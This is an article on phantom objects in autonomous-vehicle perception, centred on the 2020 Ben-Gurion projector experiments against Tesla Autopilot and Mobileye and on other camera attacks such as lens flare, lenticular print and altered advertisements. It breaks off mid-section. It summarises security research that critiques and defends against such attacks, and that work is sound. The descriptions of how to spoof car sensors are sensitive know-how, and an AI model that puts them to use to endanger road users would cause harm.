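# Phantom objects in the camera and lidar perception of autonomous vehicles, and the 2020 Tesla Autopilot experiments

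## How a driving system decides that something is in its path

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance use cameras and other sensors to detect what is on the road ahead, and their software brakes or steers in response. Sometimes the software detects a person, vehicle or road sign that is not there. Projected images, laser pulses aimed at a sensor and accidental reflections can all cause this. In the best-known demonstration, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues reported in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) that a Tesla had braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS), such as Tesla's Autopilot, is software that warns, brakes or steers while a human remains responsible.

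A false detection does not always make the car brake. Sensor data passes through several stages of software before the system applies the brakes, and any of these stages can discard a false object.

### Terms

A phantom is a projected or displayed image that has no depth but that a driving system mistakes for a real object. A split-second phantom appears so briefly that a human driver is unlikely to notice it. A sensor ghost is a false object that arises without an attacker. For example, a car's radar signal can bounce off a metal barrier and return by an indirect path, making the system detect an object on an empty stretch of road.

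Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. An injection attack is spoofing that adds false points or objects, and a removal attack makes a real object disappear from the sensor's output. Phantom braking means that an assistance system brakes with no obstacle that would justify it. The term covers every cause, so a driver's complaint of it is not by itself evidence of an attack or of any particular fault.

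Deliberate and accidental causes call for different remedies. An attacker can change methods after a manufacturer blocks one. An accidental cause, such as a badly placed reflective sign, stays the same, but it is there every day and thousands of cars drive past it.

### Who is driving

The danger posed by a false object depends partly on whether anybody is watching the road. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a commonly used standard from an international body of vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes in plain words who does what at each level.

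| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed, continuously | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Drives and watches the road |
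| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives while engaged | Takes over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within a limited service area | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

An SAE automation level describes the feature running at a given moment, not the car. SAE leaves automatic emergency braking outside the levels because it acts only for a moment, while NHTSA counts it under level 0. It can make a car brake for something that is not there even when no driving automation is engaged.

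According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), manufacturers are legally liable from level 3 upwards, which is one reason they hesitate to offer such systems. BMW is discontinuing its level 3 system in this year's revision of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Private cars therefore mostly stay at level 2 or below, where a driver can in principle overrule a false object by pressing the accelerator. Waymo's robotaxis, the standard example of level 4 in Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026), have no driver to do this.

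### From sensor to brake

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second, reaches a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead in a little over two seconds if it doesn't brake. A system that processes 20 frames a second has about 43 frames in which to find the pedestrian and respond.

A camera produces a grid of colour values. A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, which gives a set of points in space called a point cloud. For each frame, a trained model called an object detector marks where in the image or point cloud it detects cars, people or signs, and gives each detection a confidence score. The software discards detections that score below a set threshold.

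Next, the tracking software links detections across frames. It predicts where the pedestrian should appear in the next frame, looks for a detection nearby, and corrects its estimate. Many systems do this with a Kalman filter, whose central step is short:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the designers trust the sensor relative to the prediction. If the prediction is 29.3 metres, the measurement 29.9 and K one half, the new estimate is 29.6. A single outlying measurement therefore moves the estimate only part of the way towards it. Trackers also commonly wait for several detections before they treat an object as established, and then keep tracking it through short gaps in detection. Waiting for three frames at 20 frames a second takes 0.15 seconds, in which the car travels about two metres.

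Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one model of the surroundings. Some designs fuse the detections before tracking, while others track each sensor's objects separately and then merge the tracks. A prediction module then estimates where each object will go, and the planner checks whether the object's path and the car's will meet. For a stationary object, the basic measure is the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If that time falls too low, the planner commands braking and the control software applies it.

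*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, traces errors along this chain to find out which of them change the vehicle's movement. A false object generally has to persist over several frames and lie close enough to the car's path to require a response. In a removal attack, the attacker must likewise suppress the real object repeatedly, because tracking tolerates an occasional missed detection.

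Later stages can enlarge errors as well as filter them. A false vehicle at medium distance may be too far away to justify hard braking, but if it appears to move, the prediction module may forecast that it will cut in front of the car. Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on recorded driving data, switching a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the original track and the new one was still too short to support a forecast, so the system had no predicted movement for a vehicle it was still detecting.

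The survey covers only systems built from separate modules. Some newer designs train one large network to turn camera images into driving commands, which makes it harder to tell at which point the system would discard a false object.

### Why a camera detector accepts a picture

Engineers train a camera detector on a large collection of road pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and given them labels such as "pedestrian", "car" or "stop sign". The model proposes its own boxes and labels. A formula measures how much these differ from the human ones, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the error on pictures held back for testing is low enough.

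In this way, the model learns which visual features go with each label. A pedestrian has a typical outline, edges where the legs meet the road, and a typical range of colours and proportions, and so does a good photograph of one. If the collection contains only real pedestrians, and no projections or posters labelled as such, training never penalises the model for accepting a picture as a real pedestrian. The model can then score extremely well on its test set and still have no basis for telling a real pedestrian from a picture.

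An object's height in a single camera frame does not determine its distance. An object of height H at distance d produces an image of height f × H / d, where f is the focal length of the lens. A person 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres therefore fills as many rows of the frame as a picture of a person 0.9 metres tall at 15 metres. The software has to infer the distance from other cues, such as where the feet touch the ground or how the view shifts as the car moves.

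Nassi and colleagues insist that phantoms are therefore not bugs in the usual sense. The fault comes from what the model had the chance to learn, not from a coding mistake that an extra line could correct. This convincingly explains the detector's error, but the detector is only one stage of the chain, and the argument does not explain why the rest of a car would act on an object with no depth.

### What lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors add

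A flat image on the road surface has no body for a lidar to measure. The sensor sends out a laser pulse, waits for the echo and calculates the distance d from the elapsed time t and the speed of light c:

d = ct / 2

A lidar sensor measures the distance to an object by timing the echo of a light pulse and halving the distance the light travelled, since the pulse goes out and back. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has covered 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement at many vertical and horizontal angles to produce a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, gives the range of such sensors as over 200 metres. An echo from 200 metres takes about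 1.3 microseconds to return.

The most common type of lidar measures distance by recording when the light on its receiver crosses a threshold, so light from another source that arrives at the right moment can pass for an echo. Guo (2025) explains in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* that background light and other devices can disturb this type of sensor, whereas a lidar that continuously varies the frequency of its beam and compares the echo with the outgoing light does not respond to ordinary stray light in the same way.

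Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed. It works in darkness and bad weather but shows shape only coarsely. According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, this low resolution makes radar weak at telling one kind of object from another. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a systematic review, lists ghost objects and signals that arrive by several paths among radar's main limitations. Ultrasonic sensors use sound and reach only a few metres, so they cannot detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. They serve mainly for parking and other low-speed manoeuvres, according to *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*.

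### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a report of an object that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is. Designers can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and they make this trade-off first in the sensor itself.

Guo sets the lidar's threshold at five times the typical fluctuation of the background signal. At that setting noise alone crosses the threshold in fewer than 3 of 10 million comparisons. The receiver in this example makes 400 comparisons while it waits for one echo, so roughly one firing in 8,700 into empty space would still yield a false point. The same formula gives the cost of other settings:

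- With the threshold at four times the noise, about one such firing in 80 yields a false point.
- With the threshold at six times the noise, false points nearly disappear, but the weakest usable echo has to be 20% stronger. Echo strength falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor that reached 200 metres now reaches about 183, even before any loss in the air.

Stray single points do little harm, because a detector looks for clusters. False objects are more serious, and even a low rate of them adds up. At 20 frames a second, a system processes 72,000 frames an hour, so a detector that reports one false object per million frames would report one about every 14 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would produce 72,000 false objects a day.

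A stricter confidence threshold would reduce the number of false detections, but it would also discard real objects that score poorly, such as a pedestrian at dusk, half hidden behind a parked van. Waiting for a detection to appear in several frames is often the better remedy, and it works best when errors in different frames are independent. If they all were, three in a row would occur only once in a billion billion frames. But a reflection or a picture on a billboard is still there a twentieth of a second later, and the detector is likely to make the same mistake again, so tracking objects across frames removes flicker far better than it removes phantoms and sensor ghosts.

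The two errors also carry different risks. Needless braking may cause a rear-end collision, while failing to detect a pedestrian may kill them. Nassi and colleagues suspect, from the car's behaviour, that Tesla had adopted a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an object that only its camera detects.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An experiment on a real car or sensor shows that an effect is physically possible for that model, with that software, at that distance. If a car brakes for a projection on a closed road, the test does not show how often anything similar happens in traffic, and a software update may change the result within months.

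Road records, such as complaints to regulators, recall files and crash reports, cover ordinary driving by very large numbers of cars, but they seldom identify a cause. Drivers report what alarmed them, and the records often omit the total distance driven, so a count of complaints does not give a rate of events.

Simulations allow researchers to repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times and change one thing at a time, but the results depend on how realistic the tested software is. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a driving system, although real systems have safeguards that this model lacks. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of objects and may not forecast movement at all for an object that is nearly stationary. An attack that relies on a false forecast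 for a parked car would fail against it. The survey also found a larger gap, since researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion.

Track tests put the whole vehicle on a closed course, with its real brakes and all its sensors. They can show whether a perception error changes the car's speed, but they allow few repetitions, and the course is less cluttered than a public road. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), on the feature that keeps a set distance from the car in front, stresses that drivers and basic safety mechanisms can stop an attack before it does harm. A test that leaves them out will overstate the danger at level 2.

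Tests of defences need the most careful reading, because the rate at which a defence rejects real objects matters most and is the hardest to measure. Suppose a filter checks 5,000 real road signs and wrongly rejects none. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, a car that checks one sign in every frame, at 20 frames per second, would wrongly reject about 43 an hour.

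## The 2020 experiments on Tesla Autopilot and Mobileye

Ben Nassi and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, tested two driver-assistance products then on sale, Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO. The Mobileye is an add-on device with a camera behind the windscreen and a small display that warns the driver. It cannot brake or steer, so a phantom can at worst mislead the driver.

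Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues described the first Mobileye tests in *MobilBye*, published in June 2019. The team published a first round of Tesla tests in January 2020 and a second in October 2020. It repeated parts of both in two workshop papers in February 2021 and a magazine article in 2023. Some figures in these accounts conflict.

In the table, HW 2.5 and HW 3 are successive generations of Tesla's Autopilot hardware.

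| System | Site | What the researchers showed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO in a Renault Captur | White screen, car moving at about 25 km/h | Projected speed-limit signs | False speed limits on the display |
| Mobileye 630 PRO in a Renault Captur | University street | Speed-limit sign projected from a drone onto a building | Display showed 90 km/h where the limit was 30 |
| Tesla Model X, HW 2.5 | Closed road | Pedestrian projected onto the road | Car slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
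| Tesla Model X, HW 2.5 | Road with a yellow dividing line | Projected lane markings | Car crossed the line |
| Tesla Model X, hardware version not given | White screen 2 metres from the car | Stop sign lasting from 1 to 24 video frames | Car detected every sign that lasted more than 416 milliseconds |
| Tesla Model X, HW 3 | Closed campus road | Stop sign shown for 500 milliseconds in an advertisement | Car stopped |

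### Which signs the Mobileye accepted

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, reports tests in which the researchers changed one feature of a sign at a time and drove towards it. Colour made no difference, and the Mobileye device accepted even a black-and-white sign. But it ignored a speed limit shown in any of seven wrong shapes, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star.

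The researchers also projected 21 speed limits that drivers would not normally see, from 0 to 200. The device ignored 15 of them and correctly read one, a limit of 5. It misread the other five, reading 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The paper concludes that such signs mislead the system effectively, which is too strong a claim when the device read only 6 of the 21. It read 69 as 60, which shares its first digit, rather than as 70, the nearest round number. The device apparently matched the image to the most similar sign it could recognize and had no rule about which numbers make sense.

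The Mobileye missed signs less than 16 centimetres across but detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. It evidently did not reject signs for being far smaller than real ones.

To test the effect of daylight, the researchers made 20 drives for each hour of the day. They had some success at every hour and the most in the evening and at night, when there is less ambient light to wash out the projection. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above* (2019), the brightest condition was roughly noon on a cloudy day, so the results give little evidence about direct sunshine. A sign shown for 100 milliseconds was enough to fool the device. Shorter flashes failed, probably because they fell between the camera's frames.

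The researchers then replaced the white screen with a building, projecting a sign onto it from a drone as the car drove past. The display showed a limit of 90 km/h on a 30 km/h street. In the second round, a road sign hidden in an advertisement also triggered false notifications, according to Nassi and colleagues' abstract summarising the October 2020 paper. The drone test was the closest the series came to a remote attack, but the system it fooled does not control any part of the car.

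### The pedestrian on the road

For the best-known Tesla test, the local authorities allowed the researchers to close a road. The team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road and drove the Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car identified the figure as a real obstacle and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023) gives these speeds, which match those Nassi and colleagues had posted on their project page in January 2020.

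Press accounts described a stronger result than the 2023 article does. In October 2020, WIRED reported that the team had made a Tesla stop for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. Cyber@BGU, the university's cyber-security group, reposted the report as *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*. The 2023 article describes a car that slowed by 4 mph and does not specify how long the pedestrian appeared.

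That article describes a single drive, and one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. The article does not report how long or how hard the car braked. The team did not test higher speeds, at which a car would have to detect the figure from further away, where a projection looks smaller and fainter. The researchers credit Autopilot with the braking, but because Tesla's software is closed, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Autopilot's cruise control or the automatic emergency braking responded.

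Nassi told Threatpost (*Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*) that the team had reshaped the projected figure to look right from the approaching car, because the projector stood at the side of the road. An ordinary poster or a stray reflection would seldom look right from the car by chance, so the test is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about accidental phantom braking.

In the same round, the researchers projected lane markings that veered towards the other side of the road, and the Model X followed them across the yellow line. The driver then braked and took over, according to an Ars Technica report that Cyber@BGU reposted as *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*. Its reporter thought that the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably to deliberate attempts to confuse it, and that the driver had done exactly what a level 2 system requires. This is fair for the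 pedestrian, since most people would want a car to slow down for something that looks like a person. It is less convincing for the lane markings, where the driver had to intervene because the car steered the wrong way. The driver was also expecting something to happen, unlike a driver on a public road.

### How long a stop sign has to last

In the second round, the researchers used split-second phantoms to measure how long a stop sign must appear for the car to detect it. They projected 24 videos onto a white screen two metres in front of a Model X, at 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. The sign appeared for one frame in each second of the first video, two consecutive frames in the second, and so on up to the full second.

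A phantom on a real road could appear at any moment relative to the car's processing. To imitate this, the researchers showed the sign starting at frame 1 in the first second, frame 2 in the next, and so on until there was no room left to move it. A sign lasting *k* frames therefore appeared 25 − *k* times, so the single-frame sign appeared 24 times and the 24-frame sign once. The sign appeared 300 times across all the videos.

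The Model X detected every sign that lasted more than 416 milliseconds, which is ten frames. That sounds conclusive, but 15 successes out of 15 leave a good deal of room. If the car's true detection rate for a ten-frame sign is *p*, the chance of 15 detections in a row is *p* multiplied by itself 15 times:

chance of a perfect score = *p*¹⁵

If *p* is 82%, this chance is still about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with a car that misses nearly one in five ten-frame signs. The longer signs had fewer trials, so their results are compatible with even higher miss rates, though longer signs should be easier to detect.

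| Frames | Duration | Appearances | Lowest true rate compatible with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 ms | 15 | 82% |
| 12 | 500 ms | 13 | 79% |
| 16 | 667 ms | 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 833 ms | 5 | 55% |
| 24 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 5% |

Across the videos, signs shown for ten frames or more appeared 120 times, and the car detected them every time. If it detects all of these signs equally well, this result puts its true detection rate above 97%.

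All these calculations treat each appearance as an independent trial, which is doubtful because the car, the screen and the viewing angle stayed the same. The gaps between appearances were also short, at 15 blank frames (about 0.6 seconds) for a ten-frame sign and about 0.2 seconds for a 20-frame sign. Tracking software that bridges short gaps could have treated two appearances as one continuous sign.

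The problem would be bigger if the car remembered signs for longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car passes it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically forgets within three seconds. A car parked in front of a screen never passes the sign, so if the Model X had such a memory, its first detection in each video could have carried over to the rest of the video. The 2023 article does not explain how the researchers told a new detection from a remembered one. Wang and colleagues did not name the four car models they tested, so their finding does not show whether Teslas store signs this way.

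The same memory would make a split-second phantom more effective on the road. A false sign then has to succeed only once before the car passes it. If the software gets *n* chances to detect the sign and accepts it with probability *q* each time, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

An attacker with ten independent chances at 10% each has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign, however, has to succeed every time.

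The duration test also measured detection alone, so the 100% figure is not a braking rate.

The term "split-second" may also mislead. The October 2020 abstract describes an object that appears for "a few milliseconds", but the shortest flash that fooled the Mobileye in the 2021 paper lasted 100 milliseconds, and the Tesla needed more than 400 for reliable detection. People can easily see a picture that lasts that long if they are looking at it. Whether the attack goes unnoticed therefore depends heavily on where the phantom appears, and WIRED reports that the team wrote an algorithm to find the parts of a video that attract the least attention. Neither the 2021 workshop papers nor the 2023 article reports a test of whether drivers noticed the phantoms.

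### The stop sign in an advertisement

For the road demonstration, the researchers added a half-second image of a stop sign to a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. A Model X with HW 3 approached on Autopilot. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues report in *Demo* (2021) that Autopilot identified the sign in the upper left corner of the screen and immediately stopped the car in the road.

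This reaction was stronger than the one to the pedestrian and came from newer hardware. It is also harder to interpret, because the television was a real object in the car's path, and a driver-assistance system has good reason to stop for one whatever is on the screen. An obvious control would be to play the unaltered advertisement on the same screen and check that the car drives up to it without stopping. Neither the demo paper nor the 2023 article mentions such a run. Both show the car's dashboard at the moment of the stop, and the timing suggests that the car stopped for the sign, so the researchers' explanation is probably right, though a control run would have given it much stronger support.

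The position of the screen also limits the result, because most billboards stand beside or above the road, often further from the driver's line of sight and among other signs. According to WIRED, the team believes the technique could easily be adapted to a highway billboard, but the researchers reported no test of this. The papers also do not give the car's speed or the number of attempts.

Nassi and colleagues claim on their current project page that a stop sign lasting 125 milliseconds made the Tesla stop, but the demo paper and the 2023 article both give 500 milliseconds. The shorter figure probably comes from another experiment. In January 2020 the project page gave 125 milliseconds as the duration of phantoms in an advertisement and a drone clip, but did not say that a Tesla had stopped for either. WIRED later reported that the Mobileye needed an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds)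 and the Tesla 0.42 seconds. A 125-millisecond sign would also fill only three frames of the duration test, far below the ten at which the Tesla's detection became reliable, so the 500-millisecond figure is the one to use.

The demo paper equates 500 milliseconds with nine consecutive frames, which is true only at 18 frames a second. At the common rates of 24 and 30 frames a second, nine frames last 375 and 300 milliseconds. Both are shorter than the 416 milliseconds above which the car detected every sign. Either the frame count or the duration is wrong, or the video ran at an unusual rate. It is therefore unclear whether the stop was nearly certain or lucky.

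### Did the car believe its camera over its radar?

The Model X had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. The researchers argue that readings from these depth sensors must have conflicted with the camera's, since a phantom has no depth, and that the car resolved the conflict by treating the phantom as real. The demo paper presents this as a finding of the experiment, but the team's project page calls this "better safe than sorry" policy a probable explanation.

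A picture of a pedestrian on the asphalt does not reflect radar waves the way a person standing there would. The car still braked for the picture, so its software cannot have required radar to confirm a pedestrian before any braking.

The car's braking does not prove that the software compared the two sensors and overrode the radar. A human body returns a much weaker radar echo than a car, so Tesla's engineers may have given radar little weight in detecting pedestrians. They may also have allowed the camera alone to trigger mild braking and required a second sensor for a full stop. A drop from 18 to 14 mph would fit that design, but it would also fit a car that stopped braking because the figure had disappeared from its view. The ultrasonic sensors provide almost no evidence either way because their range is too short.

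The argument is much weaker for the stop sign. A real stop sign is a flat plate, and only the camera can distinguish it from any other panel, so radar could not have contradicted the camera about what the sign said. In this test there was also a solid object, the television, exactly where the phantom sign appeared. The researchers nearly concede the point when they describe GhostBusters, their phantom-detection software, because its depth check makes an exception for road signs. Lane markings are also flat, and the 2023 article gives them as an example of something that only a camera can detect.

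Charlie Miller, then head of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would have defeated these attacks because it measures distance, regardless of the picture on a billboard. His argument is strong for the pedestrian but weaker for the stop sign, since a lidar would measure a flat panel whether the sign was real or on a screen. The car would need other information to tell them apart, such as a map of where real signs stand. Miller was also speaking for a company whose cars used lidar, and the researchers had not tested any such car.

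Nassi answered that a system that ignores every object its other sensors fail to confirm will sometimes ignore a real one, and he expected that to cause accidents. This is a reasonable defence of the policy he attributes to Tesla. The pedestrian test alone therefore does not show that Tesla made the wrong choice, because it measured the harm from reacting to a false object without measuring how many accidents the policy prevents when the object is real.

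### What the companies replied

The researchers informed both companies before publishing the Tesla results. According to Threatpost, they did so from early May to October 2019 through the companies' bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to report security flaws. The project page gives the end of the correspondence as "October 19". The 19 must stand for the year rather than the day, because the same sentence was already on the page in January 2020.

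Tesla told the researchers that it could not comment on how a car behaves after manual changes to its internal configuration. The objection had some basis, because the team had used an experimental stop-sign recognition function for one demonstration. This function was in the car's software but was not yet a normal feature. The researchers replied that they had left this demonstration out of their paper for that reason, and that they had not influenced the behaviour that made the car brake for the pedestrian or follow the false lanes.

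If their account is accurate, it answers Tesla on the first round of tests, but it does not cover the second, where the main result involved a stop sign. Neither the demo paper nor the 2023 article states whether the HW 3 car ran Tesla's standard configuration. Co-author Oleg Drokin is an independent researcher who studies Tesla's cars, so the team had unusual access to the system. Plainly stating the software version and settings would have made the test easier to judge and repeat.

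In October 2020 Tesla sent the researchers a different answer, writing that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who keeps both hands on the wheel and is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, responded that people do not use it that way. A 2019 survey cited in the Ars Technica report on the Tesla tests offers him some support, as nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. Tesla's reply is relevant to the lane test, where the driver had time to correct the steering. It is less relevant to sudden braking, because even an attentive driver can only release the brakes after the car has slowed, and the driver behind has to react too.

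Mobileye's position is documented mainly by an Ars Technica reporter who joined a conference call with its senior executives in 2019. The executives did not accept that the demonstration was spoofing, a word they reserved for inputs that a human would not recognise as an attack. In the reporter's summary, the company saw no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, because the device had been shown an image of a street sign and had accepted it. Threatpost later printed nearly the same words in quotation marks, reporting that the researchers said they came from Mobileye. The words are best read as a paraphrase rather than the company's own statement.

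The executives also argued that this level of image recognition would be good enough for partly self-driving cars, which could use conflicting information such as GPS to limit the harm. A map could show that a 90 km/h sign does not belong in a 30 km/h street, but it could not show that a pedestrian is false, since real pedestrians often appear in unmapped places.

The researchers agree with the companies that phantoms are not ordinary bugs, but they conclude that manufacturers need to change how they train object detectors or add a separate check. Mobileye took the absence of a coding error to mean that nothing needed fixing. That conclusion is hard to defend for a product meant to tell drivers the speed limit, even if one false warning does little harm.

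### Tests on newer Tesla software

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 phantom tests on current Tesla software. The results cover two generations of hardware running the software of the time, and nobody outside Tesla can say with confidence how a current car would respond to the same pictures.

The best-known recent demonstrations examined the opposite error, in which a flat picture hides a real obstacle. In March 2025 the YouTuber Kyle Paul drove two Teslas towards a wall painted to look like the road ahead, using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced assistance system. CBT News, in *YouTuber tests Tesla's FSD system, raises questions about detection capabilities*, reports that the Model Y failed to detect the wall while the Cybertruck stopped. Paul was following up a video by Mark Rober in which a Model Y drove through a similar wall, as Dnistran (2025) recounts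 in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*. Critics had objected that Rober used Autopilot and not FSD. A car that passes these tests could still brake for a projected pedestrian.

A more formal test also leaves the question open. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that FSD, driving at about 20 mph on the Mcity test track, passed all ten sampled cases in which a dummy vehicle turned across its path or a dummy child crossed the road. The speed was close to that of the 2020 pedestrian test, but the dummies were solid, and the car was right to stop for them. Other research still uses projections, such as the false lane lines in a test-track attack described in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

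A repeat on a current Tesla would also differ from the original because Tesla has since stopped relying on radar. The car would have to tell a projected pedestrian from a real one using only its cameras.

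## Other experiments that fool car cameras with light and print

In the 2020 tests, the phantoms were pictures on a road, a wall or a screen, where anyone nearby could see them. Light can also form a false image inside the camera, in the lens or while the sensor records the frame, so people on the road see nothing unusual. Where the false image forms affects how close an attacker must be and whether the method can create a false sign or only change a real one.

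### A speed limit in a lottery advertisement

A split-second phantom needs a screen that the attacker controls, as in the Tesla billboard test. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tried a printed advertisement instead. Print stays in view, so the false sign has to look like part of the design to go unnoticed.

The team first looked for features of real signs that detectors do not use. One research detector detected a sign that differed from its grey background only in having less green. Another classified the people pictured on a bus advertisement as pedestrians. The researchers then tested whether the Mobileye 630 PRO had the same weaknesses by driving a car fitted with it towards projected signs on a closed road at about 25 km/h.

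As in the team's 2021 paper, colour made no difference, and the device accepted signs in colours that real ones do not use. Ignoring colour may be sensible, since paint fades and street lamps tint it. To test context, the researchers projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the device displayed these too. This result is more significant than the one on colour, because a sign on leaves has no plate or post. But the researchers do not report how many runs they made, and the device may still have used other context, such as a sign's height above the road.

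The researchers chose a lottery advertisement for the attack because its winning numbers looked much like speed-limit signs. They changed the middle number from 35 to 30, since the Mobileye device did not recognise limits of 35. They then attached the printed advertisement to the back of a car, to imitate one on a bus, and followed the car around a closed car park with the device, which displayed a limit of 30 km/h. In another demonstration it displayed 50.

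The false limit of 50 came from a number already in the original advertisement, so the second demonstration is evidence of an accidental error, like the misread advertisements that drivers have reported from public roads. The researchers do not explain what determined which of the two numbers the device displayed, although an attacker would want to control this. They describe the change as unobservable to humans but report no test with viewers, and anyone checking a lottery ticket against the altered advertisement would find a wrong winning number.

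In the hypothetical attack, the attacker breaks into a printing house's computer and edits the advertisement file without having to visit the road. The researchers edited the advertisement themselves and did not test the break-in. Nassi and colleagues suggest that such advertisements could cause traffic jams or sudden braking, but this would require a car that obeys the signs it reads, and the Mobileye only notifies the driver. They recognise that the choice of phantom matters. A picture of a person on the back of a bus would change little, because the car has to brake for the bus anyway.

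### Patterns and light on other surfaces

A printed sign can also be visible to the camera but not to the driver. *DARTS* (2018) describes an attack that uses lenticular printing, in which a sheet of small lenses shows different images at different angles. The driver and the camera view the sheet from slightly different angles, so the driver can see a logo where the camera records a traffic sign.

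In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that resemble logos or graffiti but that detectors report as stop or speed-limit signs. The patterns succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles and light conditions. An earlier method also used a generator, but its pictures often contained the word "STOP", and 68% of participants in a user study took them for ordinary traffic signs. A high success rate means little without a test of how people read the pictures, because a picture that people read as a stop sign is a fake stop sign.

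Projected images have a limit that printed ones do not, because a projector can only add light. If the surroundings cast light of strength *A* on a plain surface, and the projector adds *P* in the brightest parts of the picture, then:

contrast between bright and dark parts = (*A* + *P*) / *A*

At sunrise or sunset on a clear day, the ambient light is roughly 400 lux, according to *SLAP* (2020). A projector that adds 400 lux makes the bright parts of its image twice as bright as the dark parts. At noon, when the ambient light is 40,000 lux, the same projector makes the bright parts only 1% brighter than the dark ones, and the image is barely visible.

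*SLAP* used projected light for the opposite purpose, to keep models from detecting a real stop sign. In dim indoor light of 120 lux, three of four research models missed the sign in more than 99% of frames. At 600 lux, the miss rates for two of these three fell to 13% and 69%. A phantom probably needs less contrast than a projection that has to disguise a real sign, which would fit the phantoms' partial success against the Mobileye around midday under cloud.

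Infrared light can hide an attack from people, because camera sensors respond to some wavelengths that people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports outdoor drives towards infrared-lit signs from 30 metres away, at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display on the sign itself. Both methods change how software reads a real sign, so they do not show that infrared light can create a phantom sign.

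### Reflections inside the lens

*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) uses lens flare to lay a projected picture over an object in a camera's view. Without flare, a projector aimed straight at the camera would have to stand in front of the object to do this. A small part of any bright light bounces between the glass elements of a lens before it reaches the sensor, and it then appears as a pale patch elsewhere in the frame. If the light comes from a projector, the patch can contain a picture. The camera's automatic exposure strengthens the effect by darkening the frame in response to the bright light, which fades the real scene more than the patch.

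This method can create a sign where there is none. Indoors, against a dark board, a research classifier recognised the intended sign in 41% of trials at one metre and 10% at five metres. When the researchers used knowledge of the classifier to design the picture, success at one metre rose to 100%. With a second camera that had a simpler lens, the success rate was 75% at one metre and 12.5% at four.

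Distance matters because fewer of the projector's pixels fall within the patch as the camera moves away:

pixels at distance *d* = pixels at 1 metre / *d*²

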